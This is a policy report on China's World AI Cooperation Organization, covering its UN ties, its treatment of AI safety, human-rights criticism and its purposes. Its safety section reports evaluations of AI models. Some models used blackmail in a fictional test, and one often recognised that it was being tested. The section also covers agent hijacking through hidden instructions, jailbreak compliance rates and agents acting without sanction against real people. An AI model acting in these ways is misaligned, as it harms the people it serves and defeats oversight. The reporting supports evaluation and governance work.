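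UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, works mainly on principles. In 2021 its members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI that calls for ethical impact assessments and rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance (UNESCO, 2021). UNESCO also helps governments assess how ready they are to use AI responsibly. WAICO has announced nothing as detailed. It could easily adopt UNESCO's recommendation as its own standard, since China and most of the other signatories have already accepted it, but it is not known to have done so.

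The UN has no counterpart to WAICO's plan to match supply with demand. Matching them may be the most useful thing WAICO could add, although the UN might not want a function so close to export promotion.

Both WAICO and the UN lack money. Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI to help developing countries, and in February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion. In July he was still preparing his recommendations. China is the UN's second-largest financial contributor, according to Treyer, and would be an obvious donor. Money that China gives to WAICO would not necessarily have gone to the fund, but how it chooses between them would be better evidence of its priorities than anything it has said about the UN's primary role.

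### What Guterres said in Shanghai

Supporters of WAICO often cite Guterres's presence at the signing and his speech the next day. The UN's official text of the speech, Guterres's *Secretary-General* (2026), mentions WAICO once, near the beginning, where he calls Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative "a very strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership" and adds that "WAICO is its natural development".

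He then turned to the Global Digital Compact. He said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table. He added that "the table has now been built through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance", which is the UN's own meeting and not part of WAICO. An automatic transcript, *Remarks by UN Secretary-General António Guterres on Artificial Intelligence*, has "is now being built", so he may have softened the claim as he spoke.

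The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted the remarks about "natural development" and a seat at the table but left out the sentence on the Dialogue that followed, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the table meant WAICO. The UN's own news service did not mention WAICO in its report (UN News, 2026, *Guterres*).

When Guterres asked his audience for "full support", he meant support for the UN's capacity-building network and the proposed fund. Elsewhere in the speech he praised China, calling its open-source strategy "an enormous global success", commending its rules on renewable power for data centers, and crediting it with helping to advance the 2024 resolution.

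### Whether his attendance was an endorsement

China's account of Guterres's meeting with Wang Yi goes well beyond the speech. The foreign ministry wrote that Guterres praised the initiative to establish WAICO and said the UN was ready to "support the WAICO in playing an important role". This is one side's paraphrase of a private conversation, and governments tend to report polite remarks as commitments. But the ministry would have risked a public correction by inventing the remark, so he probably said something friendly about working with WAICO.

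Such friendliness is fairly normal when states found an organization. In May 2025, when China and other countries signed the convention for a mediation organization in Hong Kong, the UN sent Junhua Li, an under-secretary-general. Li congratulated the signatories on behalf of the UN and Guterres, and said the UN "stands ready to partner closely" with the new body (UN, *Remarks at Signing Ceremony of the Convention*). That promise was stronger than anything Guterres said about WAICO in his speech. But Guterres himself came to Shanghai, which gave WAICO more prestige than Li's visit gave the mediation organization.

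He also had reasons to attend that had little to do with WAICO's merits. He was trying to raise money for a fund, the United States was hostile to his AI panel, and the conference gave him a large international audience. Another UN official there was more guarded. Golestan Radwan, the chief digital officer of the UN Environment Programme, said in CGTN's *World AI Conference* that more cooperation on AI was definitely needed, "But I think UN also has a lot to contribute".

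Guterres's presence is therefore good evidence that the UN's leadership did not regard WAICO as a threat, or at least did not want to call it one in Shanghai. It is weak evidence of endorsement, because he never publicly urged states to join WAICO or promised that the UN would work with it. He could not have given WAICO a legal link to the UN in any case, because the UN's member states decide that. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and WAICO will probably not have a working Council before his successor takes over.

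## What WAICO's documents say about AI safety

The founding agreement is the only one of these documents that belongs to WAICO. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it is meant to ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Chinese officials gave more detail the next day in Xi's speech and the plans released at WAIC, but WAICO's members have not adopted any of those texts.

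### Three meanings of "safe"

People use the word "safe" for at least three things in this debate:

- **Misuse and faults.** People can use AI for fraud or cyberattacks, and a badly made system can do harm without anyone intending it, as when medical software misses a tumor.
- **Human control.** An advanced AI system might act against its instructions, and people might be unable to stop it.
- **State security.** Governments want to protect their networks and secrets, and often their political order. In China this includes stopping AI models from producing forbidden content.

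A measure that addresses one AI risk may do nothing about another. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from discussing the 1989 Tiananmen protests does not make the chatbot any less useful to a hacker.

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that "safety" and "security" are generally the same word in Mandarin. Russian also has one word for both. This probably explains why SESEC's summary of the agreement refers to "secure" AI where the RCC's refers to "safe" AI. The English wording is therefore little help in determining which meaning the signatories intended.

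| Document | Misuse and faults | Human control | State security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding agreement, as summarized | Lower risks; ethical, trustworthy AI | Nothing specific | Only respect for sovereignty |
| Xi's speech | "prevent abuses and malicious use" | "always under human control" | Opposes "overstretching the national security concept" |
| Ethics action plan, as summarized | Risk tiers, privacy, bias | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
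| Agent initiative, as summarized | Cybersecurity, ethics, data protection | General safeguards on how agents operate | "Respecting diverse governance models" |

### What Xi added

*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) is much more specific than the published summaries of the agreement. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for better measures to "forestall loss of control".

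Rebecca Arcesati, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, says this is Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She is cautious about what he meant, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. But Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, and she thinks this could show concern about flaws in the models themselves. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group adds that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it only in passing.

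Observers who went to WAIC disagreed about how much had changed in practice. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin writes that contacts close to China's regulators still understood safety as security and information control. He found loss of control largely absent from Chinese AI companies' priorities. In the same collection, Paul Triolo calls Xi's remarks groundbreaking and thinks official attitudes are beginning to shift.

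Later events support Triolo's view, at least about regulators. In September, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organization Concordia AI, reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

### The ethics action plan

The International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan came out at WAIC on 17 July under the guidance of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and unnamed "relevant parties". Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) gives the most complete public summary.

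The plan calls for countries to apply ethical rules to AI systems from design to retirement and to sort the systems into risk tiers. Under a tiered approach, a government might require strict checks on software that diagnoses cancer and almost none on software that recommends films. Xinhua does not report what the tiers are or who would assign systems to them.

The drafters also want developers to share tools that explain a model's decisions, protect privacy and reduce bias. The ministry promises to bring ethics into China's education system and to protect groups such as children and people with disabilities. These aims are useful but mostly concern misuse and faults. Carrying out everything in the summary would not require testing whether an advanced model would resist being shut down.

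WAICO has no stated role in the plan. The ministry intends to work with "relevant international organizations", which could include WAICO once it legally exists, but Xinhua names only the UN's Pact for the Future and Global Digital Compact as the framework.

### The initiative on AI agents

The same day, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and other organizations proposed a second initiative, the Global Cooperation Initiative on Mutual Trust, Interconnection and Interoperability of Intelligent Agents. It concerns AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

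According to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026), the initiative's sponsors propose shared methods of identification, technical interfaces and communication rules for AI agents, along with infrastructure that does not tie users to a single company. For example, a Kenyan exporter's AI agent might one day book freight with a Chinese shipping company's agent, and each would need to know whom the other represents and have a common way to exchange offers. The sponsors also want cybersecurity measures, protection of human dignity and clearer rules for sending data across borders. Developing countries would get money, training and technical help, though CADE does not report how much money.

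Reliable identification would help safety because investigators could trace a harmful action to the agent's owner. But easier connections could let a faulty or hijacked agent reach many more systems. The summary does not make clear how the sponsors would handle that risk.

The initiative is not binding, and Digital Policy Alert's *Global Cooperation Initiative on Mutual Trust, Interconnection and Interoperability of Intelligent Agents* (2026) lists it as "under deliberation". Neither CADE nor Digital Policy Alert reports a role for WAICO. The organization's reported work on standards would make it well suited to host the initiative, but its Council would first have to take it on.

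### The tools a safety body would need

The published summaries of the WAICO agreement include none of the four main tools an organization could use to make AI safer, although the treaty itself may include some.

| Tool | Purpose | Nearest work outside WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Find out what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold | Chinese laboratories; the international network of AI safety institutes |
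| Incident reports | Let others learn from failures | A proposal at WAIC for common categories and reporting forms |
| Shared thresholds | Agree in advance which test results should stop a release | A 2025 appeal to the UN for binding "red lines" |
| Inspection | Check what developers report | Informal support at WAIC for standards modeled on the UN-linked nuclear agency |

Testing is the closest to being ready. Triolo describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory as perhaps China's most capable evaluator of advanced models. Its OpenCompass system runs hundreds of standardized tests. But the laboratory also builds models, so it may have to judge its competitors. Triolo also found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to a company's model before release.

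Chinese experts are also discussing whether countries could accept each other's test results. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, called for work on this in March as chair of a national standards group. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (2026) reports that China's AI safety association held a workshop at WAIC on international recognition of safety standards. Neither effort is known to be organized through WAICO. If WAICO did arrange such recognition, Laos could rely on a test done in Brazil instead of paying for its own.

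Collecting incident reports from members would be easier for WAICO to start, because it would need only a small staff and no power over companies. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for example, disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Other testers can use such a report to check their own arrangements.

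Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* found detailed safety proposals in China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan but said it was unclear how they would be implemented. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments made at the Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though compliance was uneven worldwide.

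### Safety as access to AI

Veronika Blablová writes in the CEIAS collection that WAICO treats safety largely as "the distribution of capabilities" to states that lack them. On this view, the main danger is that poorer countries will be left out.

Her evidence about Xi's speech is weaker than her evidence about WAICO's program. The phrases she quotes, about "historical injustice" and a "solo performance", come from his remarks on governance and cooperation, and he discussed misuse and human control separately. But she is right about the priorities officials gave for WAICO, which do not include safety testing.

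Blablová also writes that some leading Chinese models are more prone to safety failures than comparable Western ones, and hopes WAICO will encourage more rigorous testing. If 38 member governments refused to buy a model without published test results, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to provide them.

### How safe are the leading Chinese models?

Blablová does not name the studies behind her claim, and the available evidence is mixed. In an evaluation published in September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable than leading American ones to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. DeepSeek's most secure model also complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for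 the American models.

Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing and has no obvious reason to favor American companies, found a similar pattern in its own monitoring. *10 key insights*, which covers an earlier round of its results, reports consistently low risk scores for the GPT and Claude families, while the scores of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell.

Results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 are less clear. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared it with three other models. In the blackmail test, each model had 100 chances to use damaging information in a fictional scenario. The honesty test measured whether a model stayed truthful under pressure, and the jailbreak test used a fixed set of hostile prompts.

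| Test | Kimi K3 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail (lower is better) | 4%, or 22–26% | 13% | 0% | 98% |
| Honesty (higher is better) | 0.94, or 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Jailbreaks (lower is better) | 0.048 | 0.053 | 0.203 | 0.032 |

Where K3 has two results, the better one comes from Moonshot's own service, with step-by-step reasoning on and a filter blocking some requests. The worse one comes from another company's servers, with reasoning off and no filter. Because both settings changed at once, the audit cannot show which mattered more.

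K3 was no easier to jailbreak than the American models, which counts against a general claim about Chinese models. But this is one person's audit, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. K3's output also identified the scenario as a test in 91% of the unfiltered blackmail trials, so it might behave differently in real use.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how much damage the model could do. One test had 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5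 on average.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the result does not show that K3's safeguards are worse. Concordia AI reported in October that Kimi had curbed cyber offense, so the July result may no longer hold for Moonshot's own service.

Such a change would not affect downloaded copies of K3, and users can retrain those to remove the refusals. The model's capabilities therefore matter more than its refusals, and testing before release would be far more useful than testing afterwards. Webster estimates that the leading Chinese open models are roughly six months behind the best American ones. In the newsletter *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes UK AISI's warning that defenders have only "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking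 abilities may spread without the same safeguards.

### China and Russia in, the United States out

The best argument for taking WAICO seriously on safety is that its members include China and Russia, neither of which belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Webster notes that the Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from releasing open-weight models. Russia matters more as a base for many ransomware gangs than as an AI developer, so its cooperation would help in tracing attacks that use AI.

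Rivals can also agree on practical rules without trusting each other. Graylin cites the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. He suggests that jointly recognized tests and a common vocabulary for AI incidents could work similarly.

Unlike the 1972 agreement, which included both rivals, WAICO does not include the United States. Chinese experts told Webster that they expect Americans to encounter any extraordinary dangers first, yet WAICO could not make American companies report an incident or delay a release. China would also have little reason to accept strict limits on its own developers while American developers continued without them.

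Direct talks look more promising for the most advanced models. China and the United States launched an AI dialogue in May 2026, according to Concordia AI, and were discussing further talks after Xi and Trump met in the autumn. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would also bring in China, the United States and Russia through the G20.

Graylin recommends that Western governments seek observer status in WAICO and help write its evaluation standards. Graylin also reports skeptics' concern that China could use cooperation on safety to win acceptance for its controls on political content. Western governments would need to decide early what the tests are for, because a shared test for "harmful information" would raise this problem directly, while one for hacking ability would mostly avoid it.

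## Human-rights criticism and the replies to it

The founding agreement commits WAICO to what China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the "people-centered principle". A government could follow that principle sincerely and still give its people no way to challenge how it uses AI. Human-rights law allows such challenges by letting individuals make claims against the state.

Suppose a city's cameras use AI to recognize faces, and the police arrest a man the system mistook for a thief. A government with a people-centered policy might apologize and fix the software, or it might decide that the cameras help more people than they harm. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on those rights, entitles the man to challenge his detention in court and, if it was unlawful, to receive compensation from the state, even if most residents like the cameras.

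The two ideas are compatible, and many people use them together. The Global Network Initiative's *Building a Rights-Respecting Digital Future* calls for a "people-centred" information society "grounded in the promotion and protection of human rights". The Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, investors and academics, was commenting on WSIS+20, the UN's twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. Critics of WAICO worry that its agreement seems to include the "people-centred" language but not the grounding in human rights.

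### Whether the agreement mentions human rights

None of the four main summaries of WAICO's purposes and principles mentions human rights.

| Summary | Wording about people | UN Charter | Human rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | "people-centered principle" | Purposes | Not mentioned |
| SESEC | "human-centric approach" | Purposes and principles | Not mentioned |
| 孙 and 周 | AI that does good and benefits everyone | Purposes and principles | Not mentioned |
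| RCC | None | Principles | Not mentioned |

The agreement does refer to human rights indirectly, by invoking the purposes of the UN Charter, which include respect for them. A member could cite this clause if WAICO proposed something plainly abusive, but it is very general and gives the man in the example no basis for a court case.

The agreement may well mention human rights in its preamble, since SESEC's summary could have left that out. A detailed article on rights is less likely, because SESEC is a European project whose readers care about such clauses, and its summary mentions sovereignty, "civilizational diversity" and ethical AI.

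China used similar language before WAICO existed. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it set the aim of making AI benefit humanity and promised to respect humanity's rights and interests. However, humanity as a whole cannot bring a complaint if those rights are violated.

### ARTICLE 19's argument

Michael Caster heads the China program at ARTICLE 19, which takes its name from the article on free expression in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. His criticism, in the CEIAS collection, can be set out in three steps:

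1. China's idea of multilateralism rests on "cyber sovereignty", the view that each state should govern its own networks and information. In practice, this frees governments from the limits of human-rights law.
2. Institutions spread practices by training officials, setting standards, coordinating research and building lasting networks, as well as by proclaiming principles.
3. Through WAICO, governments will therefore come to see China's approach as normal and will promote it in more influential organizations.

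Caster thinks the result would be wider acceptance of state control of information and of "authoritarian tech stacks", even if WAICO did not replace any existing body. He describes China's bid for leadership as "more aspirational than impactful" so far, so he is warning about a trend and does not claim that WAICO has already done harm.

His evidence of China's aims is a position paper on cyber governance that China presented to a UN body in the week of WAICO's launch. The paper supports cyber sovereignty and each state's freedom to choose its own AI technology. It is good evidence of Chinese policy, but WAICO's other members have not adopted it.

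Caster is applying a standard that rights groups had already defended at the UN. In Derechos Digitales' *Joint Civil Society Coalitions Statement on Human Rights* (2025), a group of coalitions insisted that digital governance "is and must remain a human rights-based system" and asked governments to keep explicit references to human-rights treaties in the WSIS+20 text. ARTICLE 19's *WSIS20 Outcome Document zero draft comments* (2025) went further and proposed that states stop using digital technologies that are "fundamentally incompatible with human rights". Both documents predate the WAICO agreement and concern the UN's WSIS+20 review.

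### Does sovereignty free states from their duties?

Joining WAICO does not legally cancel the human-rights duties that states took on by ratifying treaties. Of the 37 known signatories, 31 are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy and free expression. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. Cuba has also signed but not ratified it, and Brunei, Malaysia, Myanmar and Oman have not signed it.

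However, Caster's claim is about practice, where it is much stronger. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies that offer it to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and they forbid content that incites people to overthrow the political system. A Chinese user has little chance of getting a court to overturn such a rule. It is reasonable to suspect that a government like this stresses sovereignty to avoid outside criticism.

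But many governments value sovereignty for other reasons. In August 2025, Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China at the UN General Assembly, called for fair access to AI and a full role for developing countries in governing it, in line with sovereignty, fairness and transparency, according to Xinhua. A small country may want sovereignty over AI mainly to keep foreign companies and governments from making its decisions. Readers therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether a government wants protection from a foreign power or from its own citizens.

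### Do training and standards spread a government's practices?

They can, and WAICO's reported priorities and functions cover most of what Caster describes, including training, joint research and technical standards.

A technical standard can include a political choice that buyers hardly notice. Suppose WAICO recommended a common design for city cameras that sent face images to a central police database. A city that bought compatible equipment would also get central storage, perhaps without any debate. A standard could just as easily spread the opposite choice, with images kept on the camera until a judge approved their release.

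The effect therefore depends on what WAICO teaches and recommends, which is still unknown. A cybersecurity course could make participants more tolerant of censorship if the teachers treated political criticism as a security threat, but a course on weather warnings is unlikely to. This step in Caster's argument is plausible but needs evidence, since he gives no example of a country that changed its laws or police methods after Chinese training. The course materials would be the best place to look for that evidence.

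AI models can also spread one government's rules about information. A homework helper that a Kenyan school built on a Chinese model might avoid questions about the Tiananmen protests. Developers can retrain an open-weight model to answer such questions. The American company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 and published the result. But the school would first have to notice the problem and then find someone who could fix it.

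### Would members come to see state control as normal?

This is the weakest step, because WAICO's Council has yet to meet and many signatories wanted a larger role for governments long before the organization existed. CircleID's *WSIS20 A Small Light of Hope in a Darkening Political Landscape* reports that the G77 and China were disappointed with the UN's December 2025 text partly because it gave governments no larger role in governing the internet. Russia objected to the role of the UN's human-rights chief.

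China and its neighbors had also linked sovereignty to shared AI rules before WAICO. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a text in which the SCO's members agree to coordinate governance rules and technical standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty". Nearly all of those governments, which already supported this principle, have since signed the WAICO agreement.

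Veronika Blablová doubts that WAICO is mainly a norm-setting body. She writes in the CEIAS collection that it may serve China more by giving it new partners and a "standing constituency for its UN positions". This only partly contradicts Caster, since a group of states that regularly votes with China could help China's approach gain ground.

UN votes on surveillance, internet shutdowns and free expression could eventually show who is right. A good test is whether members such as Brazil, Kenya and Georgia move towards China's positions after joining WAICO, while similar countries outside it do not. Finding only that members vote with China would not be enough, because governments that already agreed with China were more likely to join.

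### Governance by governments alone

A more immediate concern is that apparently only states and intergovernmental organizations can become observers, so ARTICLE 19 could not attend meetings in that role. It might still join one of WAICO's working groups if the Council allowed outside experts.

This matters because governments don't reliably report their own abuses. A local group that had recorded wrongful arrests based on face recognition could present its findings in person at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, but at WAICO it might need help from the government that made the arrests.

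Global Partners Digital (2025), an organization that works on human rights in digital policy, argued during the UN review that legitimate digital governance requires sustained participation, a basis in human rights, and accountability, not just consensus. By that standard, even a unanimous decision by WAICO's members would lack legitimacy if the people it affected had no part in making it.

The case for governance by states is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. Governments can claim to represent whole populations, while nobody elects an advocacy group or a technology company. Open meetings also favor those who can afford to attend. The Global Network Initiative argues that governments should not run digital governance alone, but its members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in taking part.

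That argument is weaker for governments that do not hold competitive elections. An organization could also limit companies' influence without excluding everyone else, for example by letting civil society groups speak and submit evidence while only states vote.

Western governments have also kept civil society out of drafting an AI treaty. During negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2023, states moved the drafting into a group that civil society could not attend, reportedly at the request of the United States. Civil society organizations could still comment in the wider sessions, and WAICO is not known to offer a comparable opportunity.

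### Development is also a human right

WAICO's defenders can reply that its main purpose is itself a matter of human rights. In 1986 the UN General Assembly declared development an "inalienable human right", and only the United States voted against the declaration. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights makes a right to development legally binding, and all 13 of WAICO's known African signatories are parties to it. A UN treaty also recognizes everyone's right to share in the benefits of scientific progress.

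On this view, critics pay too much attention to what governments might do with AI and too little to people who have no access to it. If software could help a rural clinic in Mozambique find tuberculosis early, patients there lose the chance of an early diagnosis when the clinic cannot get it. A body that provided the software would do more for their rights than a declaration on algorithmic transparency.

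This is a good answer to the claim that WAICO has nothing to do with human rights, but it does not answer Caster, because a clinic can have the software without the police reading patients' messages. Governments including China's agreed at a world conference in Vienna in 1993 that a lack of development does not justify restricting other rights. The 1986 declaration also describes the individual as an active participant in development, which is hard to reconcile with excluding civil groups.

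### The countries that rights-based bodies left out

Another reply is that organizations with strong commitments to human rights have done little for poorer countries. The Dutch Treaty Database lists Andorra, Iceland and Liechtenstein among the signatories of the Council of Europe's convention, and most of the others are also European or rich. The government of Zambia or Laos could fairly say that nobody offered it a comparable place.

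Guey and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. Groups of like-minded states accept fewer members for more cohesion, while WAICO accepts "normative thinness as the price of breadth". They see WAICO's design as a bet that many states will prefer an organization whose only condition for membership is sovereignty.

The reply explains WAICO's appeal, but it does not show that WAICO had to leave human rights out. The 193 states that were then members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics, which contains strong language on rights. WAICO could have copied that language without excluding anyone.

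A defender might answer that such language achieves little. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that the recommendation was voluntary and that some states known to practice mass surveillance had adopted its text against it. That is a serious weakness, but a text of this kind still gives citizens and other governments something to hold a state to, which a general commitment to people does not.

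### Western surveillance exports

Western companies have also sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. Files leaked in 2015 showed that the Italian company Hacking Team had sold spyware to Ethiopia and Sudan, both of which have since signed the WAICO agreement. Caster's contrast between authoritarian technology and "rights-based frameworks" is too simple if it suggests that the danger comes only from China.

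Western rules have gaps as well. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security, a reason governments often give for surveillance. A report for ENSURED, a European research project, notes that the convention's negotiators made trade-offs to reach consensus.

This reply is a valid objection to a double standard, but it does not make WAICO any safer. Spyware on an Ethiopian journalist's phone harms her whether it comes from Milan or Shenzhen. ARTICLE 19's proposal that states stop using technologies incompatible with human rights would cover spyware from either source.

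### Members with rights duties of their own

The best reply to Caster is that many of WAICO's members have courts and laws that limit what their governments can do with AI. In 2021 South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down parts of the country's surveillance law in a case brought by a journalist whose calls the state had intercepted. Brazil has accepted the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights since 1998. If either government bought a Chinese face-recognition system through WAICO, people could still challenge its use.

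This answers the objection for South Africans and Brazilians, as long as their courts remain independent and they can find out that the state is watching them. It does not help people in countries where judges rarely rule against the government. Russia, for example, left the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022, so Russians can no longer bring cases about new abuses to the court in Strasbourg.

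Members with stronger human-rights protections could also use their seats to help people elsewhere. Brazil or South Africa could ask the Council to require a human-rights assessment before it recommends a standard for cameras or police software, or to let civil groups join its working groups. If the Council decides by consensus, either country could block a standard it considered abusive, although China could block these safeguards in the same way.

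## What WAICO is for

Officials and analysts have given at least five explanations of WAICO's purpose:

- a remedy for states with little access to AI and little say in its governance;
- a rival maker of rules;
- a channel for spreading Chinese technology;
- a standing group of states that backs China's positions at the UN;
- a new label for aid that China already gives to individual countries.

People who disagree about what WAICO is for are sometimes describing different countries' motives. Cambodia may have signed to get better access to AI, while China may have founded the organization to win support at the UN. WAICO has not started work, so the evidence is thin and comes mostly from speeches, summaries of the agreement, and China's behavior elsewhere.

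### A remedy for exclusion

In November 2026 China still said that WAICO would concentrate on practical partnerships and capacity building in the Global South, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*. In *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, an article for a Canadian think tank, Alex He describes WAICO as a way to institutionalize China's preferred message that every country should have access to AI, that development matters alongside safety, and that global coordination should stay close to the UN.

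Some members have endorsed this account. President Tokayev of Kazakhstan said WAICO could become a leading international institution, according to Xinhua. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results such as wider access to advanced models and computing power, Caixin Global reports. Hasan Muhammad, a columnist in Karachi, wrote in *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance* (2026) that "unilateral governance" was giving way to something more representative. The two leaders were speaking at China's conference and the column appeared in a Chinese state outlet, so none of the three was well placed to criticize China.

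This explanation is right only if many countries are excluded, WAICO can help them, and helping them is a large part of why China founded it.

The exclusion from technology is real, but exclusion from governance is more debatable because every UN member can now attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Still, a small country has little influence in a yearly meeting of 193 states and might have more in a group of 38.

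WAICO could fairly easily arrange courses and help ministries use open models. Hun Manet's request for computing power would be much harder to meet. Lim and Wen (2026) note in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* that Chinese companies train their models with restricted access to the most advanced chips. Any of these chips that China sent to Cambodia would leave fewer for its own developers.

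China's motive is the hardest part to establish, and praise from members does not reveal it. Kazakhstan, for example, had commercial reasons to be polite. Kazakh and Chinese organizations signed more than 70 deals worth over $15 billion around the time of the conference, according to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026).

Tokayev's offers are more informative than his praise. Besides a regional office, he proposed hosting WAICO's first meeting in Astana, Kazakhstan's capital, according to the Kazakh presidency's website, Akorda. China is not known to have accepted either offer. It would give up almost nothing by holding the first meeting in Astana, and doing so would show that it was willing to share control of the organization.

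The remedy explanation would look much weaker if WAICO's help went mainly to countries useful to China, while those with the least AI, such as Lesotho, received little.

### A rival maker of rules

Many outside analysts see WAICO mainly as an attempt to influence the rules for AI. According to *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), a comment by the London think tank Chatham House, China wants WAICO "to counterbalance the US in shaping global AI norms". Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds that China's bid to set rules would attract little interest without impressive Chinese AI models.

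According to The Diplomat's *Keep an Eye on China's AI Governance Offensive* (2026), China's work on AI norms aims to catch up on the technology and export "illiberal values". Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) had already warned about Chinese diplomats' campaign at the UN in May, in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*.

Some Chinese evidence supports this view. Lim and Wen report that on the day of the signing, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, wrote that China wanted to explore "another order". The account does not make policy, but it is prominent and unlikely to contradict the government on such a subject. The RCC's summary of the agreement also lists technical standards first among WAICO's functions.

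The main objection is that WAICO seems to lack the powers of a rule-maker. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, started from China's 2025 proposal and described a much stronger organization that would harmonize safety standards, monitor whether states complied, help to transfer technology and prevent its concentration. WAICO is meant to work on standards and access to technology, but no published summary mentions any power to monitor.

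Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation makes a narrower version of the argument that avoids this objection. According to India's World, he describes China's strategy as "selective shaping". In his view, China concentrates on areas where it has an advantage, especially technical standards, capacity building and coalitions of developing countries, rather than trying to redesign all of AI governance.

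Heng Wang, a law professor in Singapore, had already used the same phrase in *China's Approach to International AI Governance* (2025). Wang contrasts China's role in AI with its entry into the World Trade Organization, when it had to adapt to rules that others had written. If China learned from that experience, it would want to be involved while standards, such as those for AI agents, are still unsettled.

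Selective shaping can work without power over national law. If purchasing officials from twenty countries learned to ask for the same specification when buying AI agents, companies that wanted those contracts would meet it, even if no parliament had voted on it. Treyer thinks the Chinese-founded organization for linking power grids could have a similar influence through its technical committees.

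Even if members' policies came to resemble China's, WAICO might not be the cause. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a 2026 essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Arindrajit Basu attributes the spread of internet controls, such as network shutdowns and content blocking in India and Indonesia, mainly to domestic politics. He also thinks developing countries are unlikely to adopt China's whole approach to AI, since many of them also value human-rights safeguards.

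It is also unclear which organization WAICO would rival. Lim and Wen write that many analysts compare it with Pax Silica, but Pax Silica mostly concerns supply chains and does not write general rules for AI. WAICO and Pax Silica compete more directly for partners and customers. SESEC's comparison with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence fits rule-making better, though that body has no power over national law either.

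If WAICO still had no working group on standards after two or three years, it would be hard to defend the claim that China founded it to make rules.

### A channel for Chinese technology

In the INSS paper, Vaknin calls WAICO "not an end in itself, but a mechanism" for spreading Chinese technology and deepening China's influence. The argument assumes that membership will make countries more likely to adopt Chinese products, and that countries will come to depend on the technology they adopt.

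In the CEIAS collection, Alicia García Herrero argues that China has a commercial reason to want open-weight models to become the world's default. China cannot easily match American companies' spending on closed models, and if open-weight models became the default, those companies would lose customers and have to charge less.

Treyer mentions a harsher version, in which China uses openness to drive out competitors, as Uber used low fares. The comparison only partly works. Uber could raise its fares once rivals had left, but a Chinese company could charge only for its next model, not for one that people have already downloaded.

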